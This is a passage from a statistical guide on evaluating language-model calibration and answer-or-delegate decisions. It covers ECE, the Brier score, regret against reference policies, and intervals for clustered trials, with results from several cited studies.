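In simulations with 100 trials, the method's 90% intervals had coverage close to or above 90% and were shorter than those from two other methods with adequate coverage. In the simulations that varied the number of bins, coverage fell below the target only when there were ten bins and the confidences were strongly skewed. The method is largely untested at 50 trials.

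Sun and colleagues also applied it to four open language models that answered 100 multiple-choice questions on business ethics and stated their confidence. Ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3% for Llama-2-7b-chat, 13.9% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 9.0% for Qwen-3-8B and 7.2% for Qwen-3-14B. Only Llama-2-7b-chat was significantly miscalibrated. This is plausible because a calibrated model's ECE would average 14% with 100 trials spread evenly across 20 bins.

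However, the theory behind the interval requires confidences that cover the whole possible range, with no bin holding a large share of the trials. A model that gives 95% confidence on more than half the trials violates this condition, as does the two-level model in the 50-trial example. The simulation test would be a useful check in such cases because it uses the model's stated confidences.

### Two steadier measures

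Much of the upward bias comes from estimating accuracy separately in each bin. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between confidence and outcome over all trials, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 80% confidence, a right answer scores 0.04 and a wrong one scores 0.64. Because the Brier score is a simple average, it has no small-sample bias, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the trial scores divided by √n, the formula used in *Calibration without Ground Truth*.

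An even simpler measure is mean confidence minus accuracy, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports as the calibration gap, alongside the Brier score and ten-bin ECE. A positive gap means overconfidence. Chance differences in opposite directions cancel, so a calibrated model has an expected gap of zero with any number of trials.

| Measure in the 50-trial example | Observed value | Expected if calibrated |
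|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.188 | 0.070 |
| Squared calibration error, uncorrected | 0.047 | 0.008 |
| Squared calibration error, corrected | 0.037 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.295 | 0.189 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | 0.156 | 0 |

The Brier score has a 95% interval of 0.295 ± 0.070, which excludes the 0.189 expected from calibrated confidences. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy is 0.656 − 0.500 = 0.156. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the 50 differences between confidence and outcome, 0.526, divided by √50. The gap's 95% interval, 0.01 to 0.30, just excludes zero, so the model was probably overconfident on average, but the amount could be anything from negligible to severe.

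As Kumar and colleagues point out, the Brier score is the sum of squared calibration error and a second term, which depends on how well the confidences separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) likewise describes the score as reflecting both calibration and useful variation in confidence. In the example, the uncorrected calibration error contributes 0.047 and the second term 0.248, so most of the score comes from how poorly the model's confidences separate right answers from wrong ones.

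Baseline accuracy strongly affects the second term. A model that gets half its questions right and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gets 95% right and always states 75% confidence is underconfident by 20 points, yet it has a much better score of 0.0875. An evaluator can compare Brier scores between models on the same questions, but the more accurate model may score better despite worse calibration.

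Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 25 questions and gets 70% of them right in the long run, and states 30% on another 25 and gets 50% right. Its true gap is zero, although every confidence it states is wrong by 20 points. In a delegation test, such a model would answer too many of the first group itself and delegate too many of the second. With 50 trials, an evaluator could report the gap and the Brier score with their intervals, and add ECE only alongside the value simulated for a perfectly calibrated model.

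## How does the teammate's accuracy change regret and its interval?

A model that answers a question wrong loses little if the teammate would probably have missed it too, but a lot if the teammate is nearly always right. For the same 50 decisions in the shared example, regret rises from 0.17 with a teammate who is right 10% of the time to 0.29 with one who is right 90% of the time. The interval is narrowest between these two accuracies. These figures measure regret against a policy chosen with hindsight about which answers are right. Other reference policies give very different results.

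### Three reference policies

Hindsight regret is the loss against a policy that answers exactly the questions the model gets right and delegates the rest.

Fixed-policy regret uses a much weaker reference, the better of always answering and always delegating. Always answering scores the baseline accuracy, p, and always delegating scores the teammate's accuracy, t.

Self-judged regret treats the model's stated confidence as its true probability of being correct, and counts a loss only when a decision contradicts that confidence. A model that is 80% confident should answer if t is 0.7 and delegate if t is 0.9.

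The table applies all three to the shared example, again assuming the model stated 80% confidence on the 32 questions it answered and 40% on the 18 it delegated.

| Teammate accuracy | Expected team score | Hindsight regret | Fixed-policy regret | Self-judged regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.376 | 0.174 | 0.124 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.520 | 0.230 | −0.020 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.664 | 0.286 | 0.236 | 0.064 |

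At t = 0.5, the model scores almost a quarter of a point per question less than the hindsight policy and slightly more than both fixed policies, and its choices are always consistent with its confidence. At t = 0.9, its confidence of 80% implies that it should have delegated the 32 questions it answered. At that confidence, the expected loss is only 0.1 points per answer, so its self-judged regret is 0.1 × 32/50 = 0.064. Its regret against the hindsight policy is more than four times as high because 15 of those answers were wrong.

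### The interval around hindsight regret

As before, a wrong answer costs t points and a needless delegation costs 1 − t. If a is the share of all trials that the model answered wrongly and b is the share that it delegated despite being right at baseline, then:

hindsight regret = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Each trial has a loss of t, 1 − t or 0, so regret is an ordinary average with an ordinary standard error. The variance of a single loss is the average squared loss minus the square of the average:

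variance = a × t² + b × (1 − t)² − regret²

In the example, a is 15/50 = 0.30 and b is 8/50 = 0.16. At t = 0.1, the variance is 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.16 × 0.81 − 0.174² = 0.102. The standard error is √(0.102/50) = 0.045, and the half-width is 1.96 × 0.045 = 0.09.

| Teammate accuracy | Hindsight regret | Half-width | Share of regret from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 65% |
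| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 94% |

The interval is narrowest when the teammate's accuracy, t, is near 0.5, because either kind of mistake then loses about half a point. With a very weak or very strong teammate, a few trials lose almost a full point and the others almost nothing, which makes the average less stable. At t = 1, regret is the rate of wrong answers, 15/50, with a Wald half-width of 0.13. At t = 0, it is the rate of unnecessary delegations, 8/50, with a half-width of 0.10.

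The rise in regret from 0.17 to 0.29 is uncertain, because the difference is 0.11 with a half-width of 0.15. Regret rises because the model answered more questions wrongly (15) than it delegated needlessly (8), and another set of 50 questions could reverse that order.

This interval can also fail in the same way as the Wald interval. Suppose a model working with a teammate at t = 0.9 gives no wrong answers in 50 trials. The formula then puts the probability of a wrong answer, the mistake that adds more regret, at zero. But the Wilson interval for 0 of 50 extends to 7.1%, so wrong answers could still add as much as 0.9 × 0.071 ≈ 0.06 to the long-run regret.

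### The direction of the mistakes

Unlike regret, Ackerman's teammate-weighted confidence score shows whether the model tends to be overconfident or underconfident. In the example, the score is 0.60 × t − 0.32 × (1 − t), where t is the teammate's accuracy. The score and its interval are −0.23 ± 0.17 at t = 0.1, 0.14 ± 0.13 at t = 0.5 and 0.51 ± 0.17 at t = 0.9. The same decisions therefore look underconfident when t is below about 0.35 and overconfident when it is above.

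This is reasonable, since a good decision-maker would adapt to the teammate. But an evaluator who tests only one value of t can't tell whether a model has a general preference for answering or has just failed to adapt. Ackerman found a fairly general preference in the OpenAI models. Across four models, two question sets and two formats, 15 of the 16 results showed a significant bias towards answering.

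Baseline accuracy affects regret and the confidence score differently. If a model gets 45 of 50 questions right, one more wrong answer raises regret by t/50 but the confidence score by t/5, because the score averages over only the five wrong trials. Regret therefore avoids AUROC's problem with a small group of wrong trials, but it also gives those trials little weight.

### How much of regret reflects self-knowledge

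A model that delegated 18 of the 50 questions at random would have an expected score of 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × t. The model in the example scores 0.02 more than that at every value of t. This gain is the part of its score that comes from choosing which questions to delegate. It equals 2p(1 − p) × (AUROC − 0.5), where AUROC is calculated from the decisions to delegate. In the example, the gain is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, with a half-width of about 0.07.

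Regret rises by two-thirds from the weakest teammate to the strongest, while this gain stays the same. The whole increase comes from a delegation rate that suits the weakest teammate better than the strongest. At t = 0.9, answering a randomly chosen 64% of the questions would add 0.64 × 0.4 = 0.256 to regret compared with always delegating, and the model's self-knowledge reduces that by only 0.02.

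The teammate's accuracy also limits how much self-knowledge could add to the score. The hindsight policy scores p + (1 − p)t, which exceeds the better fixed policy by the smaller of (1 − p)t and p(1 − t). When p is 0.5, perfect self-knowledge would add 0.25 points per question with a teammate at t = 0.5, but only 0.05 with one at 0.1 or 0.9. A low fixed-policy regret means little when the teammate is much better than the model, because always delegating would score close to the maximum.

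The score in a real game has a further source of error, because models sometimes change their answers. In Ackerman's game, their answers differed from baseline on nearly 30% of the questions they chose to answer. At that rate, about ten of the 32 answers in the shared example would change. If changes from right to wrong outnumbered changes from wrong to right by two, the team score at t = 0.5 would fall from 0.52 to 0.48, and the model would no longer beat either fixed policy.

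Ackerman's second interim report, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, separates three causes of a lower team score in models that did well on GPQA but not on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered too often, Claude 3 Haiku delegated too often, and a DeepSeek model changed too many correct answers. Only the decisions to answer or delegate could reveal a lack of self-knowledge.

### Random answers from the teammate

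The calculations above credit each delegated question with t points, but in a game the teammate gets each question either right or wrong. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), for example, a model delegates simple arithmetic questions to one of two simulated peers, and the chosen peer returns the correct answer with a fixed probability. An evaluator who scores the actual outcomes adds the random variation in the teammate's answers to the uncertainty about the model.

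Each delegated question then has an extra variance of t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 0.5. There, the 18 delegated questions add 18 × 0.25/50² = 0.0018 to the squared standard error of regret, raising it from 0.0012 to 0.0030. The half-width grows from 0.07 to 0.11 at t = 0.5, from 0.09 to 0.10 at t = 0.1, and from 0.11 to 0.12 at t = 0.9. The t = 0.5 case therefore loses most of its advantage.

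If the experimenter set t, there is no reason to accept this extra noise. The evaluator can run the game with random outcomes and still use t instead of those outcomes to compute regret.

A real teammate's accuracy varies between questions. A human chemist might get 90% of the chemistry questions right and 30% of the others. If the model delegates mostly chemistry questions, scoring them at the chemist's overall average would understate the team's score. The evaluator therefore needs the teammate's actual answers, preferably to every question and not only the delegated ones, and has to accept the wider interval.

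### Bias in the better-of-two comparison

Fixed-policy regret requires the larger of p and t, but the evaluator usually has only an estimate of p, the baseline accuracy. Suppose the true values are both 0.50, and t is known because the experimenter set it. If the estimate of p is 0.56, the evaluator compares the team with 0.56. If the estimate is 0.44, the evaluator compares the team with t, 0.50. Overestimating p raises the reference score, while underestimating it leaves the score at 0.50, so the reference is too high on average.

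*Valuing Winners* (2026) studies the same problem in choosing the best arm of a randomized experiment. When two independently estimated means are equal, it gives the bias as √[(σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2π)]/√n, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of single observations and n is the number of observations for each mean. Right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 when accuracy is 50%. With 50 trials each for the model and the teammate, the bias is then 0.040. If the experimenter knows t, σ₂ is zero and the bias is 0.028.

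The bias shrinks quickly as the gap between the two accuracies grows, because the wrong policy then rarely scores higher in the sample. These values come from the normal approximation, with both accuracies fairly close to 50%.

| True gap between p and t | Bias, t known | Bias, t estimated from 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.040 |
| 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

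In the example, the team beats the better fixed policy by 0.02 at t = 0.5. A bias of 0.028 could hide a true advantage of that size. The bias is largest where self-knowledge could help most.

The bias also grows with the number of policies. An evaluator might compare the team with the best of ten confidence thresholds, all tried on the same 50 trials. For ten independent policies with equal true scores near 0.5, the bias would be 0.11. The general upper bound in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) is 0.21 for this case. Neighbouring thresholds lead to mostly the same decisions, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still exceed the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

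A common remedy is to split the trials, pick the policy that scores higher on one half, and estimate its score on the other half. This removes the upward bias, but the evaluator sometimes picks the worse policy, which makes the reference too low. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that this downward bias can be larger than the upward bias from taking the maximum. With p = 0.6, a known t of 0.5 and 50 trials, taking the maximum makes the reference too high by 0.002 on average. If the evaluator splits the trials into two halves of 25, they pick delegation 15% of the time, and the reference is too low by 0.015 on average.

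More simply, an evaluator can avoid taking a maximum by reporting the team's gain over always answering and its gain over always delegating, each with its own interval. The evaluator can then claim that the team beat both policies only if both intervals lie above zero. At t = 0.5, both gains in the example are 0.02, with half-widths of 0.08 and 0.11, so the data don't show that the team beat either policy.

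### Which models beat both fixed policies

Ackerman compared team accuracy with the higher of the model's own accuracy and the teammate's. Of the 17 models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a team accuracy above both on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In the large majority of cases, team accuracy was well below the higher of the two.

Ackerman reports these two gains as point estimates. With 400 to 500 questions, the interval for team accuracy alone has a half-width of four to five points, so the gain on GPQA is only slightly larger than the noise, while the gain on SimpleQA is clearer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also the best of 17 models, and selecting the best model tends to exaggerate its gain. The better-of-two bias understates gains, but with this many questions it is at most about one and a half points, too small to explain why the other models fell so far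 short.

The other models may still have self-knowledge, since many of them showed a significant relationship between their decisions and their baseline results. But when p and t differ, a model must first make up for the points it lost by giving questions to the weaker party. With a gap of 40 points and 36% of questions given to the weaker party, that loss is 14 points, far more than the weak self-knowledge in Ackerman's data could recover.

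### What the model can learn about its teammate

The formulas treat t as known. The evaluator may know it, but in the Delegate Game the model has to infer it from 50 example questions. At t = 0.5, the teammate's score on those questions has a standard error of seven percentage points. A model can therefore make good use of everything it has seen and still have positive regret against a policy that knows t.

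An error in the model's estimate of the teammate's accuracy, t, adds little regret on average. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has confidences spread evenly from 0% to 100% and delegates whenever its confidence is below its estimate of t. If the estimate is seven percentage points too high, the model wrongly delegates the 7% of questions whose confidences lie in that range and loses an average of 0.035 on each. Averaged over all questions, the loss is about 0.0025, which is negligible next to a half-width of 0.07.

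The loss is spread less evenly across games if many questions have the same confidence. Suppose the model is correctly 40% confident on 18 of the 50 questions, and t is 0.5. In about 6% of games, the teammate would get fewer than 20 of the 50 examples right. The model would then estimate t below 0.4 and answer all 18 questions itself, adding 0.036 to its regret. An interval computed across the trials of one game wouldn't capture this variation, because every decision in the game relies on the same 50 examples. Repeating the game with new examples would show how much regret varies.

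Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a bound on regret for a related problem, in which an agent decides partway through a task whether to pass it to a stronger agent. The agent learns from n labelled past runs how its signals relate to success. With high probability, its regret against an oracle policy is at most proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many runs halve the bound.

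Uncertainty about t probably explains little of the regret in Ackerman's experiments. His second interim report describes a version of the game with no teammate, where the model could pass on a question. The same general pattern appeared, with some models passing too often and others too rarely.

Some written explanations also show models making poor use of what they knew. Grok 3 had seen its teammate get 5 of 50 questions right (Wilson interval 4% to 21%). It still delegated a question on which its own baseline answer had a probability of 0.74, partly to see whether the teammate had specific knowledge. If that probability was a fair estimate of the chance that its answer was correct, delegating lowered its expected score by about 0.64 points.

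### Profit when half the tasks are possible

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) replaced the teammate with a choice to accept or decline work. A model received nine Python programming contracts, one at a time. Success earned $1, failure cost $1 and declining paid nothing. After each accepted contract, the model was told whether it had succeeded.

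They built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model in the original test had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts, each possible or impossible, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and they used each sequence once, so half of the 512 contracts at every position were possible. Always accepting and always declining both have an expected profit of zero, while perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

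In this design, declining is equivalent to delegating to a teammate with t = 0.5, except that every gain and loss is doubled. In the shared example, the 17 right and 15 wrong answers would earn $2 over 50 contracts, or $0.04 per contract. Because half the tasks are possible, expected profit equals half the difference between the acceptance rates for possible and impossible tasks, which is the AUROC of the decision minus 0.5. Self-knowledge can help most under this design. The scores of both simple policies are also fixed in advance, so there is no better-of-two bias.

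For the profit intervals, Barkan and colleagues computed Clopper-Pearson limits for the two acceptance rates and combined them conservatively. For the lower profit limit, the most cautious combination pairs the lowest plausible acceptance rate for possible tasks with the highest for impossible ones. The upper limit uses the reverse. In the shared example, the acceptance-rate limits are 46.5% to 85.1% for right trials and 38.7% to 78.9% for wrong ones, which would give a profit interval from −$0.16 to $0.23. Treating the two errors as independent gives −$0.09 to $0.17. The cautious interval is almost 50% wider than necessary because both rates are unlikely to be at opposite extremes at once. With 256 possible and 256 impossible tasks and the same acceptance rates, the half-widths would be about 6 cents for the cautious interval and 4 cents for the one that assumes independence.

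GPT-4.1's profit stayed near zero throughout the series. Claude 3.5 Sonnet began by accepting far too many contracts but was accepting about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. The AUROC of its stated confidence didn't improve. A model with a badly placed acceptance threshold can earn more by moving it, without getting better at predicting which tasks it will complete successfully. In the earlier example, where the model's normally distributed signal has an AUROC of 0.70, it earns about $0.02 per contract if it accepts 99% of the possible tasks. It earns $0.14 if the threshold is midway between the two groups.

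The task selection probably makes the profits larger than they would be on ordinary work. The 464 tasks, out of 1,140 in the full benchmark, exclude any that some models solved and others failed. Success is presumably hardest to predict on those excluded tasks.

### Regret by the model's own confidence

Wang and colleagues measured self-judged regret in a test where the model could answer or abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. At confidence c, answering has an expected score of c − λ(1 − c), which is positive when c is above λ/(1 + λ). For a penalty of 10, this threshold is 91%. Regret is zero when the decision agrees with the threshold. Otherwise, it is the expected score lost, divided by 1 + λ to make different penalties comparable. This equals the distance between c and the threshold.

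The threshold has the same role as the teammate's accuracy, so a penalty of 9 creates the same decision as a teammate with t = 0.9. Ackerman's probability-weighted confidence score uses the same distances, with token probabilities in place of stated confidence. It subtracts the total distance for mistaken delegations from the total for mistaken answers, then divides by the sum of the two totals, so it shows the direction of the mistakes but not how much regret they cause.

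When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as high as 100, the models still answered almost every question. The table gives results for three of the ten models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Both score columns are also divided by 1 + λ.

| Model | Average confidence | Self-judged regret | Actual score | Score if it had followed its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-Think | 0.935 | 0.025 | −0.790 | −0.369 |
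| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |

Qwen has the lowest self-judged regret of the ten models and GPT-5-nano the highest, but Qwen lost more points than GPT-5-nano. Self-judged regret estimates each loss from the model's own confidence, so an overconfident model gets credit for right answers it never gave. Qwen was so confident that answering seemed almost justified even at severe penalties. Following its confidence would have improved its score by 0.421, 17 times its self-judged regret.

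Underconfidence can have the opposite effect. On the easier GSM8K mathematics questions, GPT-5-nano had a self-judged regret of 0.049 over all penalties, but following its confidence would have slightly lowered its score, from 0.434 to 0.425. Self-judged regret therefore measures how consistent a model's actions are with its confidence, and an evaluator needs actual scores to know whether the decisions were good.

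The results for HLE come from 128 questions at each penalty, and the tables give no intervals. However, a score between 0 and 1 with an average of m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), which limits how wide the intervals could be. The half-width is at most 0.08 for GPT-5-nano and 0.03 for Qwen, so the difference between them is clearly not just sampling noise. For Gemini-3-Flash (0.084) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.097), the half-width is at most about 0.05, so their order could easily be due to chance.

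Barkan and colleagues found better consistency, with models making approximately rational decisions given their stated chances of success. The two results are compatible. Barkan and colleagues' contracts always had equal gains and losses, and Wang and colleagues also found high consistency on the harder benchmarks when penalties were 5 or less. Barkan and colleagues also fitted each model's threshold to its decisions instead of deriving it from the payoffs, which made the test easier to pass. Their models still made poor decisions because the stated chances were too high.

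### Regret given the available evidence

Chu and Huang compare each decision with the one a perfect reasoner would make with the same evidence. In one of their tasks, a model assigns each of three jobs to a partner or pays for a guaranteed backup. The partner has a 70% chance of being good, with a 90% success rate, and a 30% chance of being weak, with a 30% success rate. If the partner succeeds at the first job, delegating the last one has an expected cost of 3.18, compared with 3.50 for the backup. If the partner fails, delegating the last job has an expected cost of 5.88. Paying for the backup after a success therefore has a regret of 0.32, and delegating after a failure has a regret of 2.38.

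The regret calculation includes what the model could learn for later decisions. In a route-planning task, reserving the routes of two advisers has a slightly lower immediate cost than relying on one, 1.837 against 1.860. But relying on one shows whether that adviser's route works, which helps with the next two jobs. If every later decision is the best possible, the total expected cost is 9.28 after reserving both routes and 8.68 after relying on one adviser, so reserving both has a regret of 0.60. In 15 tasks where the first step with the lower immediate cost led to a higher total expected cost, Claude Haiku 4.5 took that step every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

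To combine tasks with different regret scales, Chu and Huang divide each regret by the difference between the worst and best available actions. With only two actions, every mistake has a normalized regret of 1. In the partner task, the mistakes with regrets of 0.32 and 2.38 therefore count equally, and average normalized regret is the error rate. Decision points in their benchmark average four actions, so normalized regret usually still partly reflects how bad a choice was.

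| Model | Decision accuracy | Normalized regret | 95% interval for regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% | 0.07% to 0.40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% | 0.67% to 1.79% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% | 2.79% to 4.69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 7.99% | 6.51% to 9.50% |

Gemini made fewer errors than DeepSeek but had three times the regret. DeepSeek's errors may each have added less regret, but unreadable responses could also explain the difference. An unreadable response counts as an error and ends the task, which leaves at most two later decisions unmade. DeepSeek missed 82 decisions this way, so at least 41 of its 77 errors were unreadable responses. Regret can't be calculated for a response without a readable action, so DeepSeek's average regret may leave out more than half of its errors.

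Chu and Huang computed the intervals from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of the benchmark's 74 blueprints, the templates they used to build the 324 scenarios. They resampled whole blueprints because scenarios from the same blueprint are related. GPT-5.6 Sol's interval depends on only ten errors in 972 decisions, few enough for a bootstrap to be unreliable.

Chu and Huang score each action by its expected cost, so a partner's lucky success doesn't directly lower a model's regret. They also fixed the partner's random outcomes in advance, so two models that take the same actions see the same results. But each model played each scenario only once, so the intervals cover the choice of blueprints but not how much a model's decisions would vary if it replayed the same scenarios.

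## What if the trials are not independent?

The intervals so far assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Many evaluations break this assumption. An evaluator may ask each question several times, write many questions from one template, or run a game with the same 50 examples of the teammate's work throughout. Trials that share a question, template or set of examples form a cluster and tend to have similar outcomes. An interval calculated without accounting for this is usually too narrow, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

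### Fifty questions asked ten times each

Suppose every score has variance v, each cluster has k trials, and any two scores in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum of a cluster's scores then has variance kv from the individual scores, plus k(k − 1)ρv from the pairs. Adding up the clusters and dividing by n² gives the variance of the overall average:

variance = (v/n) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* takes from survey research. Dividing n by it gives the effective number of trials, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative:

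effective number of trials = n / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When each cluster is one question asked repeatedly, ρ is the share of the variance that comes from some questions being harder than others. If the model always gets certain questions right and the rest wrong, ρ is 1 and repeating a question adds no information. If it has the same chance on every question, ρ is 0 and every answer counts as an independent trial. In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Those chances have variance 1/12 and a single right-or-wrong score has variance 1/4, so ρ is 1/3.

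The table applies the formula to 50 questions asked ten times each, with 50% accuracy. The last column gives the coverage of a 95% interval that treats the 500 answers as independent.

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Correct half-width | Coverage if clustering is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.4 points | 95% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 6.0 points | 84% |
| 1/3 | 125 | 8.8 points | 67% |
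| 0.6 | 78 | 11.1 points | 56% |
| 0.9 | 55 | 13.2 points | 48% |
| 1 | 50 | 13.9 points | 46% |

The bottom rows are realistic for many evaluations. Ackerman ran the short-answer baselines and all the delegation decisions at temperature 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. Ten runs at that setting would give nearly identical answers. Even when answers vary, repeats can't raise the effective number above the number of questions divided by ρ. In Miller's case, that limit is 150.

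Treating repeated runs as independent also makes the AUROC interval too narrow. If a model gets the same 45 of 50 questions right in each of ten runs, it produces 450 right and 50 wrong answers. At an AUROC of 0.70, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a half-width of 0.07 for those counts. But the model missed only five different questions, and the half-width for 45 right and 5 wrong is 0.21.

### New answers, new questions and new histories

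The correct width of the interval depends on whether the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about only the questions tested or about new questions too. In Miller's case, the half-width is 3.6 points if the same 50 questions would be asked again and only the model's answers could change, and 8.8 points if the questions could change too. Treating all 500 answers as independent gives 4.4 points, which is wrong for both purposes.

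Results also vary with the prompt and the teammate history. For example, the earlier model with evenly spread confidences delegates whenever its confidence is below the teammate's score on the 50 examples. At t = 0.5, that score has a standard deviation of seven points, and the delegation rate rises and falls with it.

| Design | Half-width within one history | Half-width including new histories |
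|---|---|---|
| One game, 50 trials | 14 points | 20 points |
| One game, 500 trials | 4 points | 15 points |
| Ten games, 50 trials each, new history each time | not applicable | 6 points |

A tenfold longer game barely helps. One history is one cluster, and no method can estimate the variation between clusters from one of them.

An evaluator who uses a bootstrap chooses the imagined repetition by choosing what to resample.

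| What the evaluator resamples | New answers | New questions | New histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers within each question, keeping every question | yes | no | no |
| Whole questions, with all their answers | yes | yes | no |
| Whole games that all used the same questions | yes | no | yes |
| Whole games with different questions | yes | yes | yes |

The second row also covers new answers, because the differences between questions already include the random variation in each question's answers. The same reasoning applies to templates, which is why Chu and Huang resampled whole blueprints.

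### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which don't require a separate estimate of ρ. The evaluator subtracts the overall average from every score, adds up these differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares. Taking the square root of that sum and then dividing by n gives the standard error. If scores in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the standard error is larger because their differences add up instead of partly cancelling, as they would if the scores were unrelated.

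Suppose the 50 questions in the shared example came from ten templates with five questions each, and the model got 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0 of them right. That is 25 in total, an average of 2.5 per template. The squared differences from 2.5 add up to 30.5, so the standard error is √30.5/50 = 0.110, compared with 0.071 if the trials were independent. About 20 independent questions would give the same standard error as these 50.

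Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public benchmarks. The effective numbers below follow from his ratios.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error divided by simple error | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
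| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in ten languages | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but provides much less information about performance on new passages. It has about 16 questions per passage, compared with three or four in RACE-H, and its results within a passage are also more alike.

When each question is asked more than once, Miller advises averaging the scores for each question and computing the standard error from those averages. Fifty questions asked ten times each therefore count as 50 observations.

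### When there are few clusters

A clustered standard error is less reliable when there are fewer clusters. The ten templates give only ten totals for estimating the spread, so two corrections matter. Miller's formula divides by the number of clusters, whereas an ordinary sample variance divides by one fewer, so the standard error here is 5% too small. The multiplier should also come from the t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of clusters, which gives 2.26 instead of 1.96. Together, these corrections raise the half-width for baseline accuracy from 22 to 26 points, compared with 14 if the questions are treated as independent.

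Agresti and Coull's results showed that the t multiplier helps little for independent right-or-wrong trials. It matters when trials are clustered because the spread between clusters is uncertain.

Anglin tested the alternatives on groups of texts written by the same person, which pose the same statistical problem as questions from the same template. In the simulated population, a classifier's accuracy averaged 90% but varied between people, with ρ about 0.1. Anglin drew 1,000 samples for each number of people from 5 to 50, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. When the average was 30, intervals that ignored the clustering had about 65% coverage, close to what the design effect predicts.

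The best analytic method uses an ordinary Wilson or Agresti-Coull interval with an effective number of trials in place of the actual number. It estimates ρ from the data, uses that estimate to calculate the effective number, and multiplies the result by (1.96/t)², where t is the multiplier for the number of clusters. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the Agresti-Coull version had 94.7% coverage, or 93.0% without the (1.96/t)² factor. For the ten templates, the Wilson version gives an interval from 27% to 73%.

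The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters with replacement and recomputes the metric each time. It also works for AUROC and regret, which have no simple clustered formula. But it can only resample the observed clusters. In Anglin's simulations with 30 texts per person, its coverage never reached 95% and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people. Adding an artificial person with one success and one failure raised coverage to only 91.7% with 20 people.

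A hierarchical bootstrap first draws people and then redraws texts within each person. With the same artificial person added, its coverage reached 94.7%, but this was partly an accident. The differences between people's averages already include chance variation from their texts, so redrawing the texts counts that variation twice. At 30 texts per person, the double counting widens the interval by about 11%, which happens to offset how much too narrow the interval would be with only 20 people. At three texts per person it adds 22%, and Anglin found those intervals too wide.

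Clustering also makes the accuracy estimate less precise for a fixed number of texts. For 400 texts, with 90% accuracy and ρ at 0.1, Anglin gives a half-width of 4.3 points with ten texts per person and 9.3 points with 50. The second design has only eight people, so part of the increase comes from the correction for few clusters.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model treats the accuracy on each cluster, such as the questions from one template, as a draw from a common distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution together. If the AI answers all five questions from a template correctly, the estimate for that template falls below 100%, towards the other templates' results, and it moves further when those results are close together. The interval for overall accuracy includes the uncertainty about the spread.

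*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested this approach on simulated clustered data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova drew an overall accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, an accuracy for each cluster around it, and then right or wrong answers. In small samples, neither simple nor clustered standard errors gave correct coverage. Only the Bayesian model that included the clusters gave correct coverage at every sample size.

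As in their test with independent questions, the prior matched the simulated data, which favours the Bayesian method. In further simulations with other distributions, Bayesian coverage generally didn't fall below that of the standard-error methods. The simulated clustering was also strong, with a median ρ of 0.59 under their assumptions, far above Anglin's 0.1. Stronger clustering makes the problem harder for every method that estimates the spread from a few clusters.

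They knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this kind of data. Anglin's adjusted intervals now provide one for moderate correlations, but results at one correlation and one accuracy don't show that the intervals would work at a correlation of 0.59.

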